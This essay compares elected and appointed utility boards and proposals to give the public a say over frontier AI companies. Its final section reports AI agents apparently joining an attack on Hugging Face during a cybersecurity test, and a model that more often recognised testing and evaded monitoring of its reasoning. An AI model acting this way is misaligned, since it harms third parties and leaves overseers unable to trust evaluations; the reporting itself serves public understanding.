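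Berry also thinks such governments together tax too much. The country has about 35,000 special districts (Berry 2008, *Piling on*), and some places have a dozen or more layers of local government. Each layer can spend on the people who want its service and spread the cost over every taxpayer, so none has much reason to hold back. This applies less to utilities, which get most of their money from charges for what customers use, so a power board that overspends has to raise its own rates. Central Basin was closer to Berry's description because it charged residents through the county's property tax bill.

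Mullin reached a less pessimistic conclusion in *Governing the Tap*, a study of local water policy that compares the conservation, land use and contracting policies of special districts with those of other local governments. She found that the effect of specialization depends on how the institutions are set up and how severe the problem is, and that special districts offer the most benefit when the problem is least severe. This is plausible, since a city council will deal with a drought that threatens to empty the reservoir but may neglect a slow leak that a water board has time to fix.

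Berry and Mullin could both be right, because a separate board draws more attention to an issue, and whether that is good depends on whose attention it draws. Clarke and Hansmann (2025) add that single-purpose governments work best when all members want the same thing from the service, much as farm cooperatives tend to stick to one crop. Households mostly want cheap, reliable power, but a data center and a retired couple may disagree about who should pay for a new gas plant.

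This research compares voting for a board that runs one service with voting for a city council that runs many. Because both bodies are elected, none of the studies shows how elections compare with appointments.

### Competitive elections and clean water

The most useful recent study is by Bodéré and colleagues, who collected data on 273 California cities and 551 special districts that supplied drinking water between 2003 and 2022. All had elected leaders, but some elections were far more competitive than others. In Santa Fe Springs, every council election was contested and the average winning margin was 1.8 percent. In 2019, one water district near Sacramento held its first election in 43 years.

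They measured pollution, roughly, as the share of about 70 regulated contaminants that exceeded the legal limit in a given year, counting a federal violation as one more. They compared places with more and less competitive elections, adjusting for income, population, water source, rainfall, county and year. The average pollution score was 0.030. The score was 0.012 lower where elections were always contested than where they never were, a gap equal to 40 percent of the average. It was 0.016 lower where every election was held on a federal election day. The result for contested elections is only marginally significant, but water was also cleaner where incumbents faced close races.

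A utility's performance might affect how much competition its elections attract, since dirty water can provoke people to run for office. The researchers therefore looked at governments that changed their election dates, many because of a state law that required some to move starting in 2018. 115 governments moved to federal election days, while 85 continued to vote on other dates. Pollution fell by an average of 0.064 over the eight years after the move. If the move had no effect, there would be about a 6 percent chance of a result at least that large, so the estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

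That number is also suspiciously large, though the direction of the effect is more believable. If it uses the same scale as the others, it is about twice the sample's average pollution score, so a typical government would have ended up with pollution below zero, which is impossible. The improvement also came quickly, although investments in water systems usually take about three years to show results. Bodéré and colleagues suggest that officials knew the change was coming and started early, which is possible because the law passed in 2015.

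They also found that more state and federal grant money led to more investment, and that the response was stronger where elections were more frequent (0.48 against 0.33). Both estimates are imprecise, and the gap between them is only about half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Using a model of how politicians and voters behave, the researchers estimate that about 39 percent of these governments, serving 64 percent of Californians, invest too little in clean water. Further investment there would bring each household an average net benefit of $42 a year. If every government had consistently contested elections, places with the worst pollution would invest over 25 percent more often, and households there would be up to $20 a year better off. The results also suggest that many officials would like to invest but can't, especially in small systems with few highly paid,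 skilled staff, so electoral pressure alone may not be enough.

Who can vote may matter as well as competition. Owen found in the Yale Law Journal that many western water districts don't let people without land vote or serve on the board. In *Linking variation in water democracy to system performance on the human right to water*, Dobbin, Fencl and McBride (2025) classified the voting rules of 2,405 California water systems, public and private. Most of the rules were more restrictive than those of ordinary American elections. Systems in which only property owners could vote were more likely to be at risk of becoming unaffordable. Those that gave residents no vote were far more likely to depend on a single source of water, which leaves them exposed if that source fails.

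The Los Angeles Times reported that about 9 percent of the fully democratic systems were failing the state's standards, compared with 13 percent of those with limited voting rights and a similar share of those with none. This doesn't show that voting makes water safer, because the systems without voters are in the poorest communities, and many are probably trailer parks or other tiny private systems that would struggle under any voting rules.

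### Violations at public and private utilities

Size is a problem for nearly every comparison of water systems. Dobbin and Fencl (2022) counted health violations at all 2,895 of California's community water systems from 2012 to 2018. These are the main types, leaving out state and federal systems and a dozen joint authorities that had no violations:

| Type of system | Systems | Median population served | Share with a violation | Average violations per system |
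|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 317 | 22,795 | 25% | 1.43 |
| Independent special district | 566 | 1,885 | 23% | 1.80 |
| County-run | 183 | 350 | 30% | 3.08 |
| Investor-owned utility | 220 | 1,695 | 18% | 1.49 |
| Owned by its users | 652 | 124 | 33% | 2.34 |
| Mobile home park | 375 | 108 | 33% | 2.30 |
| Other private | 482 | 79 | 37% | 3.36 |

Neither special districts, most of which have elected boards, nor investor-owned utilities are clearly safer. The two types serve similar numbers of people at the median, and the investor-owned utilities look somewhat better overall. But among systems serving fewer than 500 people, investor-owned utilities averaged 2.54 violations, above the statewide average of 2.27 for all systems, while special districts stayed below that average.

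A national comparison is less favorable to public ownership. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) found that publicly owned facilities violated the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalize them. Fining a public utility is awkward because its customers end up paying, and a local government can also complain to politicians about its regulator.

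Although this finding is about ownership rather than how boards are chosen, it matters for elected boards because outside regulators are supposed to prevent a board's worst mistakes. If regulators are more lenient with public bodies, they provide less protection than they appear to.

### Prices and reliability

Public power customers in the United States pay less on average than customers of investor-owned utilities and spend less time without power. Much of this advantage comes from cheap hydropower, tax-free borrowing and compact territories rather than from governance. Federal law gives public bodies and cooperatives first claim on electricity from federal dams, and public utilities pay no federal income tax.

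Self-selection makes public and private utilities even harder to compare. A town that runs its utility badly may sell it to a private company, so the failure no longer counts among public utilities, and towns with unusually competent officials may be more willing to start one. UCLA School of Law's *Electric Utility Governance and Decarbonization in Los Angeles County* (2025) warns that municipal utilities don't necessarily do better on every outcome, though many advocates assume they do.

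Koh and colleagues tried to separate the effect of size from the effect of cheap capital. They compared the costs of generating electricity from steam at 61 public and 121 private utilities in 1986, which leaves out hydropower. Capital was 25 to 30 percent cheaper for the public utilities. If capital made up half of a utility's costs, that alone would cut its total costs by around 13 to 15 percent.

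Small public utilities had lower costs than private utilities of the same size, but large ones had higher costs. If both had paid the same input prices, public utilities would have been cheaper only below an output of about 58,500 megawatt-hours a year, and just seven utilities in the sample were that small. Because public utilities actually paid less for capital, they were cheaper up to about 725,000 megawatt-hours, roughly what 70,000 homes use. Most of the cost advantage of small public utilities therefore came from the tax exemption that made their capital cheaper.

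They attribute the pattern to people in big jurisdictions voting less and watching their officials less closely. But they didn't measure how closely voters watched, and large public utilities might differ from small ones in other ways. Their formula also implies that every doubling of output raises a public utility's costs by 20 percent relative to a private one's. A tenfold increase in output would raise them by 83 percent, which is hard to believe. The results are better evidence that small public utilities can compete with private ones than that large ones can't.

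Kwoka (2002), in *Governance Alternatives and Pricing in the U.S. Electric Power Industry*, compared prices across many American utilities. After adjusting for costs and subsidies, he found that public utilities charged significantly less than private ones, and that households gained the most. Utilities whose governing bodies held open meetings also charged less. This finding is more direct evidence about the effect of a board's own rules than most of this research offers, though well-run utilities may be more willing to open their meetings to the public.

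Politicians might also hold prices down until after an election. To test this, Boylan (2018), in *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?*, compared prices in election years with those in other years, using national data from 1964 to 1979 and from 1990 to 2014. Elections for governor changed the prices of investor-owned utilities more than elections for governor or mayor changed those of municipal utilities, the opposite of what critics of public ownership would expect.

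He suggests this is because state politicians influence private utilities' rates, while local politicians set those of city-owned ones. State voters know less about their officials than local voters do and disagree more about what they want, so a short-lived price cut is more useful to a state politician. The effect was generally small, and it was strongest in the most corrupt states.

But municipal prices were slower to follow changes in costs. When fuel prices rise, a utility that delays its rate increase has to use its reserves, borrow or skip maintenance, as Sacramento did at its reactor. Boylan's results make it less likely that officials regularly cut prices before local elections, but they don't show whether officials put off necessary increases for years.

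A separate board may be more willing than a city council to raise rates. The UNC Environmental Finance Center's *How You Pay For It Matters* (2013) studied water utilities in North Carolina and Georgia, including 302 that changed their rates between 2008 and 2011. The typical independent authority set higher prices per gallon and raised them more than city councils and county commissioners did. But overall, the center found little sign that the form of government consistently affected rates or finances. The study compared separate boards with general governments, not elected boards with appointed ones.

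### Elected and appointed officials

City treasurers offer a cleaner comparison, because some California cities elect them and others appoint them to do the same job. Whalley's *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers* found that appointed treasurers reduced a city's cost of borrowing by 17 to 31 percent. The two groups paid about the same on new debt, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Appointed treasurers did much better at replacing expensive old debt with cheaper loans, which takes more skill. They also often had more education.

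Appointed officials also did better at running elections. Ferrer (2025), in *To Elect or Appoint?*, found that appointed local election officials raised turnout by 1 to 2 percentage points compared with elected ones. They seemed to get more resources, communicate more with voters and shorten waiting times. Ferrer attributes this partly to better-educated officials and closer supervision.

Both jobs are mostly technical, and almost everybody agrees on what a good result is, such as the city paying no more interest than it has to. A utility's general manager has a similar job, and elected boards already appoint that manager. But directors also have to decide questions that financial training doesn't settle, such as whether to close a coal plant or charge data centers more.

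The evidence on boards is more favorable to elections. Between 1997 and 2016, New Jersey's elected school boards were more likely than its appointed ones to reduce long-term debt and interest payments. School boards are more like utility boards than treasurers are, since both kinds of board have part-time members who set policy and hire a professional to carry it out. But less debt isn't always better, because a utility could keep its debt low by refusing to borrow for a new treatment plant, and the old one could then fail.

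### Electing the regulator instead

In about ten states, voters also have a say over investor-owned utilities because they elect the commissioners who regulate them. Governors or legislatures choose the commissioners in other states.

In *Voter power and electricity prices*, Primeaux and Mann (1985) expected elected commissioners to keep rates lower, especially once energy costs had become a political issue in the 1970s. They found no consistent, statistically significant difference. They offered three possible reasons. People may stop paying attention because they assume that an elected regulator is on their side. Fuel prices, legal procedures and the courts leave commissioners little room to cut rates. And a commission without enough competent staff can't tell whether a utility's request is justified, however its members were chosen.

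Later work found more of an effect. Kwoka found that prices were lower where voters elected the commissioners than where the governor appointed them, although industrial customers seemed to have more influence over elected commissions. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), used data on American states over time and also found that elected regulators were more favorable to consumers.

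Their explanation is that few people choose a governor because of the electric company, since a candidate for governor also takes positions on schools, taxes, crime and much else. The governor can therefore appoint a regulator whom the company likes and lose few votes. When voters elect the regulator separately, electricity is the only issue, and a candidate who favors the company loses votes. Berry starts from the same separation of issues but concludes that interest groups gain from it. The disagreement is over whether ordinary people vote in the regulator's election and know what it is about, which is more likely when their bills are rising.

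These studies have their own selection problem. Many of the states that elect regulators are in the South or on the Great Plains, where electricity has long been relatively cheap, and states that choose to elect them may have a political culture that would have favored consumers anyway. Companies can also spend money to get friendly candidates elected, much as the data center developer tried to do in Imperial Valley.

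Voters do sometimes notice. In November 2025, after a series of rate increases, Georgia voters removed two Republican members of the commission that regulates Georgia Power, the state's largest utility. The Democrats who replaced them each won more than 60 percent of the vote in a state that usually elects Republicans to such offices. Anger about bills was probably the main cause, though Democrats did well across the country that day. The commission has five members, so the two new members still needed a third vote to change rates.

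## Proposals to elect those who govern AI

Voters in Omaha or Sacramento can influence what a data center pays for electricity, but not who runs the AI company that uses it. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who won a US Senate seat in November 2026, has made the most direct proposal to change this. He wants the public to elect or appoint most of the directors of frontier AI companies. Other proposals rely on appointed commissioners, citizens chosen by lot, or AI models built by public institutions.

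### Why people want a vote

A few companies are making decisions that could affect everyone, and their directors answer mainly to investors. *First, Do No Harm*, the platform of Abdul El-Sayed's U.S. Senate campaign, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies".

El-Sayed also argues that the public helped create AI, since people's writing trained the models and their taxes paid for the research behind the internet. This is a better argument for a share of the money than for a vote, because a dangerous model could harm someone who never wrote online just as much as a novelist whose books helped train it.

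One Project, a nonprofit that promotes citizen participation in government, argues in *How to Make AI Serve the Public* that only rules that bind all AI companies can work, because every chief executive fears that a rival will go ahead if he slows down. That argument supports a common regulator more than elections for each company's board, since elected directors would face the same rivals as the directors they replaced.

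In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that, in the longer term, people will lose leverage over governments and companies if AI systems do most of the work. Governments and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. Even where people can't vote, they can strike or take their money elsewhere. Rulers of states that live on oil revenue have less reason to please citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and AI could have a similar effect. This can happen without anyone seizing power, as employers and ministries replace people wherever AI is cheaper and the companies that profit lobby for rules that speed up the change.

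Kulveit and colleagues suggest stronger democratic processes as one of several remedies, but they don't propose electing AI companies' directors, and they are unsure whether any of the remedies would be enough. Their argument makes a formal vote more valuable, since a vote doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the voter's labor. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could also ignore a board election or abolish it. If they are right, people who want such elections should set them up while the threat of a strike still gives them leverage.

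### El-Sayed's plan for company boards

El-Sayed's plan, published in June 2026, would require 50 percent of the board seats plus one at every frontier AI company to be "publicly appointed or democratically elected, not chosen by shareholders". On a board of ten, that means six directors. Directors chosen this way could not work for a major technology company afterward.

The companies would also have to become public benefit corporations, which must weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic already has this legal form, as does OpenAI's main business, so the requirement would change little at either company.

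A board majority can normally replace the chief executive and reject the budget. It could also require managers to get its approval before training or releasing a model. El-Sayed doesn't list the public directors' powers, so they would presumably have the same powers as any other majority, along with a duty under the company's charter to "first, do no harm".

He says much less about the election, and doesn't specify who would vote, how candidates would get on the ballot or how long directors would serve. He also doesn't define "frontier AI company". Six directors appointed by the president would satisfy his plan as well as six elected ones.

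If voters chose the public directors, Congress would have to create a new kind of election, because the United States has never filled an office by a single nationwide popular vote. Presidential elections go through the states and the Electoral College. If five companies each had six public seats, voters would have to fill 30 directorships. Congress could instead let each company's users or workers vote, but that electorate would leave out many of the people an accident might harm.

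El-Sayed cites as precedents the Norwegian state's role at the oil company Equinor, the public-interest directors of the Federal Reserve, and state utility commissions. Voters elect none of the directors at Equinor or the Federal Reserve, and they elect utility commissioners in only about ten states.

His later statements haven't supplied the missing details. In September, *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI* (Roth, 2026) still described the plan as one for "elected or appointed board members". A month later, *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), another policy paper on the campaign's site, called the directors "democratically appointed".

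The October paper adds a pause on frontier development until independent scientists certify that it is safe to resume, and a cabinet-level agency that could inspect companies and block releases. The elected directors would then matter less for safety because the agency could overrule them, much as the nuclear regulator could have closed Rancho Seco whatever Sacramento's voters wanted.

El-Sayed had already said that public ownership would not be enough without enforcement. In Bridge Michigan's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (2026), he asked people to imagine that the public owned half the stock but nobody enforced the safety requirements, and "something catastrophic happens". He suggested federal bank supervision as a model.

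In the same article, a spokesman for Mallory McMorrow, one of his rivals in the Democratic primary, objected to treating AI companies like utilities, calling utility regulation in Michigan "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive". This is a fair warning about a fast-moving technology, but it has little bearing on elected boards, because investors own Michigan's big utilities and a commission appointed by the governor regulates them.

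El-Sayed won the primary in August and defeated Republican Mike Rogers in November. He led 51.8 to 46.2 percent with 82 percent of the vote counted, according to Outlook India's *Abdul El-Sayed Becomes First Muslim US Senator After Michigan Win* (2026). AP's *Progressive Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race* reports that his party also took control of both chambers of Congress. He campaigned mostly on health care and money in politics, and his criticism of Israel drew much of the attention, so the result doesn't show that Michigan voters want to elect AI companies' directors.

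Abdul El-Sayed takes his seat in January 2027. On December 3 he wrote that the public could not wait any longer "to have a say" (Stanton, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed puts billionaires on notice over AI crypto fears, MLB lockout*). He again called for a pause and a safety agency, and said elected officials were responsible for keeping Americans safe.

### Half the stock and half the votes

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It would put half the stock of large AI companies into a public fund. The fund would vote those shares, but citizens would not elect anyone under the bill.

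The Senate bill would make each company issue as many new shares as it already has and give them to the government, which would then own half the company. The government would get half of every class of stock, including any founders' shares that carry extra votes, so founders couldn't use those shares to keep control. Whenever the company issued more stock, it would have to give the government enough to keep the public's stake at half.

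The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, AI chips, AI data centers or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have to split off the AI part. The fund would therefore put directors on the boards of chipmakers and data center owners as well as the companies that train frontier models.

Seven commissioners would control the votes. The president would appoint them for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders submit. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and the members for labor, AI expertise and national security. The Speaker of the House would supply them for the vice chair and the members for fund management and privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party.

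Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, minority leaders submit no lists of names to the president, although a summary of the bill describes the names as bipartisan. The bill also sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could apparently offer the president a single name.

The commissioners would choose the fund's representatives on each company's board. Sanders has promised the public "equal representation", which would mean five directors on a board of ten, one fewer than under El-Sayed's plan. Five directors could block a proposal but couldn't pass one on their own. They might not be able to stop a dangerous release, because managers at many companies can release a product without a board vote. A tied board also couldn't dismiss a chief executive who ignored half its members.

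The bill may give the fund more seats than Sanders promised. It requires the commissioners to elect as many directors as their shares allow. At many companies each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, so the holder of exactly half the shares could win every seat if a few other shareholders didn't vote. The bill shouldn't let shareholder turnout decide whether the fund gets half the board or all of it.

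The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when it went against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The commissioners would publish how they voted the fund's shares at least every three months.

The bill is unclear about whether a commissioner may also be a company director. One clause forbids it, while another requires an annual report on what "each commissioner serving on the board" has done. The inconsistency is probably a drafting mistake.

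The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank that opposes the bill, raises a stronger objection in *An End to AI Competition*, which is that directors with the same official goals would sit on the boards of rival companies. Antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director of two competitors, because the two might stop competing. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the directors have the same instructions. Some supporters of the bill might want coordination, since rivals that agreed to test their models for longer would be safer, but the ban could rule out such agreements too.

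Shareholders would almost certainly sue. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and a court would have to decide whether a tax that companies can pay only in new stock is really a tax.

The bill has made little progress. In August, BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, listed one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Sanders told NPR he plans several AI bills for next year and wants a ban on superintelligent AI, but it doesn't say whether those bills will include the fund.

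If he reintroduces it, it will probably go back to the Finance Committee, which Ron Wyden of Oregon will chair, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. President Trump could veto it. He has called the idea of the public sharing in AI's success "very interesting", but he has also resisted regulating the industry.

### Owning a company and controlling it

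Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share Bernie Sanders's goals but dislike his method. They fear that owning AI stock would change the government more than the companies. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government holding trillions of dollars in AI stock would want the price to rise, which would give it a reason to relax regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI where it does harm. They cite Norway, where they think the state's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy.

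The senator's bill partly addresses this by letting the fund's directors put safety ahead of profit. But the fund would also pay for checks to the public in proportion to its market value, so voters might resent a commissioner who delayed a lucrative model. An elected commission would probably feel that pressure more than an appointed one.

Sanders and Schneier would instead tax the companies and have governments build an "AI Public Option" to compete with them. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and public servants built on public supercomputers. They propose that public institutions "under democratic control" run such models, but don't say who would govern those institutions or whether voters would elect the people who do. They admit that Apertus can't match the performance of the best private models. A public model could pressure companies over copyright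 or transparency by giving customers an alternative, but it would do much less about a dangerous capability that only the private models have.

According to Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, argues that ownership does not equal control, and that an American fund would wrong people in other countries whose data also trained the models. She wants "international, democratic control" through new public institutions.

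As an example of her first point, a government could own half of an AI company and still depend on the company's engineers to tell it what a model can do, just as utility directors depend on their staff for forecasts. Her second point is as much a problem for El-Sayed's plan as for the bill. If only Americans elected the directors, a nurse in Manila whose hospital relied on the model would have no more say than she has now.

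The *Jacobin* article agrees with Rikap that public ownership isn't enough, and it also opposes leaving AI to elected officials. It proposes starting with whom the technology affects and how deeply, and suggests that workers who may lose their jobs could have the largest stake. This makes sense in principle, but someone would have to decide how much more say a translator whose job is at risk should have than a schoolteacher. Salt River Project has used a formula for unequal stakes since 1903, and people still dispute it.

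### Publicly owned compute

States already own some compute or plan to, though not nearly enough to compete with the frontier companies. California's legislature approved a public computing cluster called CalCompute in a 2025 AI safety law, SB 53. The law creates a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster. A state cabinet secretary appoints eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The plan depends on funding from the legislature.

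By January 1, 2027, the consortium must recommend how to govern CalCompute and how to decide who may use it. It could in principle propose an elected board. But the law requires the state to put the cluster at the University of California if possible, and the governor appoints most of the university's regents.

New York's Empire AI has gone further and has computers running at the University at Buffalo. The state launched it in 2024 with several universities and a private research institute, and they share its cost. A nonprofit corporation runs it, and its directors come mainly from the member institutions and are not elected by the public. Voters have some indirect influence over the two public university systems that are members, because the governor appoints most of their trustees, but almost none over private members such as Columbia and Cornell.

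These boards mainly divide computing time among researchers. An elected board could do that and also decide whether a hospital project should come before a start-up. But neither cluster trains frontier models, so the people who govern it have no authority over the most dangerous systems.

### Choosing citizens by lot

One Project wants the public to govern AI through citizens' assemblies rather than what it calls "popularity-contest elections". Organizers draw names by lottery, adjust the group to resemble the population, and have experts brief the members before they deliberate. Members don't campaign or owe anything to donors, which One Project thinks would make them harder to capture than politicians.

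One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly, modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens would set goals and decide which risks are unacceptable, and a technical body would turn their decisions into standards. Assemblies in states and cities would handle local matters such as data centers. One Project also wants the public to hold a "governing share" of large AI companies, through institutions independent of the government in office. That would rule out a commission appointed by a president, like the one in Sanders's bill.

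The plan doesn't specify how many people would sit in the global assembly, how long they would serve or who would choose the experts. Enforcement would depend largely on existing governments, for example through their control of advanced chips. One Project thinks the assembly could work without China if the democracies that control the chip supply cooperated. Those governments would have to obey an assembly that none of them controlled, and the plan gives them little reason to accept decisions that go against them.

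One Project exaggerates the power of earlier assemblies. It describes the recommendations of France's climate convention as binding, but the French government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland's assemblies helped break long deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion, but they could only recommend changes, and voters made the final decision in referendums. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments that grew out of another assembly's work. Ireland combined selection by lottery with referendums, and One Project itself suggests referendums to ratify what an assembly decides.

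Like elected directors, assembly members rely on information that others prepare. A utility director has several years to learn which staff forecasts to distrust, but an assembly member may have only a few weekends, so whoever selects the briefings could influence the outcome. Most people invited to join an assembly also decline, so organizers have to correct for the kinds of people who accept. However, a company can't back a friendly candidate, as the developer did in Imperial Valley, because nobody knows in advance who will be selected.

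Citizen panels on AI seem popular. One Project cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 66 percent of Americans supported panels to help set rules for AI. A panel can help set rules without having the final decision, so the poll doesn't show that people want these panels to have binding power.

### Two promises from technology companies

In 2016, less than a year after he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that he and his colleagues there were planning a way to allow "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He said that if he weren't involved himself, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

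OpenAI never held the election. The directors of its nonprofit parent choose their own successors, and since a restructuring in 2025 the nonprofit has appointed the directors of the business. OpenAI funded experiments in public input in 2023, but One Project notes that the results were never binding.

A board majority may give directors little control over an AI company. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board. Publicly elected directors could face the same threat. Having millions of votes behind them might help them resist it, but they would still need people to run the company.

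Facebook did let its users vote. Under rules it adopted in 2009, a proposed change to its policies went to a vote if it attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding only if at least 30 percent of active users took part. These are approximate figures for the three votes:

| Vote | Votes cast | Active users | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 665,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | 74% for new terms |
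| June 2012 | 343,000 | 900 million | 0.04% | 87% against policy changes |
| December 2012 | 669,000 | 1 billion | 0.07% | 88% against policy changes, including an end to voting |

After both 2012 votes, Facebook went ahead with the changes that its users had rejected. The second time, it abolished the voting system. To stop this, about 300 million people would have had to take part, more than twice as many as voted in that year's US presidential election.

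Facebook caused some of the low turnout by doing little to publicize the June vote and asking people to choose between long legal documents. Most users probably also didn't think the changes would affect them much. But even a well-run election can miss a 30 percent turnout threshold. Salt River Project's record turnout in 2026 would have fallen far short, and Imperial County's primary, held after months of argument about a data center, would probably have missed it too.

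## What carries over from utilities to AI, and what does not

Most utility directors could follow the work of a public body that buys chips, pays for electricity and allocates computing time. A company that trains frontier models produces a new one every few months, and often learns what a model can do only after building it. Elected utility boards are therefore a fair guide to electing a board for public compute, but a much weaker one to electing the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic.

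### What voters can see

Voters in Sacramento could judge Rancho Seco because they paid for it and read about its breakdowns. A compute district would give them similar evidence. Its budget and electricity use would be public, and a hospital that waited a year for computing time would complain. It would be harder to see what customers did with the chips, because a dangerous training run can use as much power as a weather simulation. The board would therefore need rules on what customers must disclose.

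The public sees much less of frontier AI development. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had joined the attack. An elected director who relied on OpenAI's briefings could not have known before July 20 that the company's agents were probably responsible.

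METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The speedup came from three models that the company had finished training between July and October and had not released. Most of what the public knows about AI's risks comes from the companies themselves, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* points out.

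Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes the findings harder to check, but argues that explaining the speedup would show rivals how to go faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the redactions irresponsible and praises OpenAI for publishing month-by-month figures on its agents. McCandlish's concern is reasonable, but it would also apply to elected directors, who might learn why the company was speeding up and be unable to tell the people who elected them.

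Utilities have hidden bad news too. Managers at the Washington Public Power Supply System suppressed a cost estimate, and Central Basin left most of a secret fund off its lists of expenditures. An elected director of an AI company would at least be entitled to see internal records, and METR's work shows how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. Voters would still have less information than utility customers, because most of a utility's expensive mistakes eventually show up in customers' bills, while a dangerous AI model may almost cause a disaster without the public finding out.

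Even directors with full access might not see everything, because an AI model, unlike a turbine, might behave differently when someone is inspecting it. OpenAI published a safety report, called a system card, with its GPT-6.2 Astra model in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the report's findings that this model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when someone was testing it, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning.

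### How fast the subject changes

Most elected power boards meet about once a month, and 40 percent of all the utilities in Buttel's survey hold no regular work sessions, which boards use for long-term planning. That schedule would probably suit public compute, because a data center takes years to plan and build. Its chips go out of date much sooner than a water main wears out, but the board could cover replacements in its annual budget.

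Frontier models change faster than utilities do. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that AI can complete, counted in the time a person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's earlier chart showed a doubling about every four months.

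If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about a fifth between monthly board meetings and more than 10,000-fold during a director's four-year term. The four-year figure isn't a sensible forecast, since it would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person five years. But even if doubling took twice as long, the length would grow about 100-fold before a director faced the voters again.

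Naam thinks such charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He looked at real tasks inside AI companies and estimated the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. In its own update, METR also reported that it had asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

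But performance on real tasks is also improving quickly. OpenAI reports that its agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Russian technology site iXBT gives these figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), along with OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Even if Naam is right about how capable the systems are today, a director elected in 2026 would face very different ones by 2028.

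Directors who meet only a few times a year would have difficulty keeping up with every AI model, whether citizens or shareholders elect them. They wouldn't have to keep up with each one if they set rules in advance. Imperial Irrigation District's tariff applies to any customer above 20 MW, so the board doesn't need to renegotiate the basic terms for each one. An AI board could decide beforehand which test results would block a release. But unlike the 20 MW threshold, which will mean the same thing in 2030, a test that identifies dangerous models today may be useless within a year, either because every new model passes it or because the models recognize it.

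### Who is affected and who can vote

A utility's voters are mostly its customers, though exceptions cause trouble at Salt River Project (SRP) and in the Coachella Valley. Buttel found that 38 percent of city-owned utilities with elected boards served people outside the city limits, compared with 59 percent of those run by city councils. Three of the eight elected boards that served people outside the city gave them a representative. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a board can include a representative for people who have no vote.

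The electorate of a state compute district would match the people it affects fairly well. The state's taxpayers would fund it, and the state's universities, hospitals and small companies would use it. Most of the noise, water use and extra demand for power would fall on people who could vote for its board.

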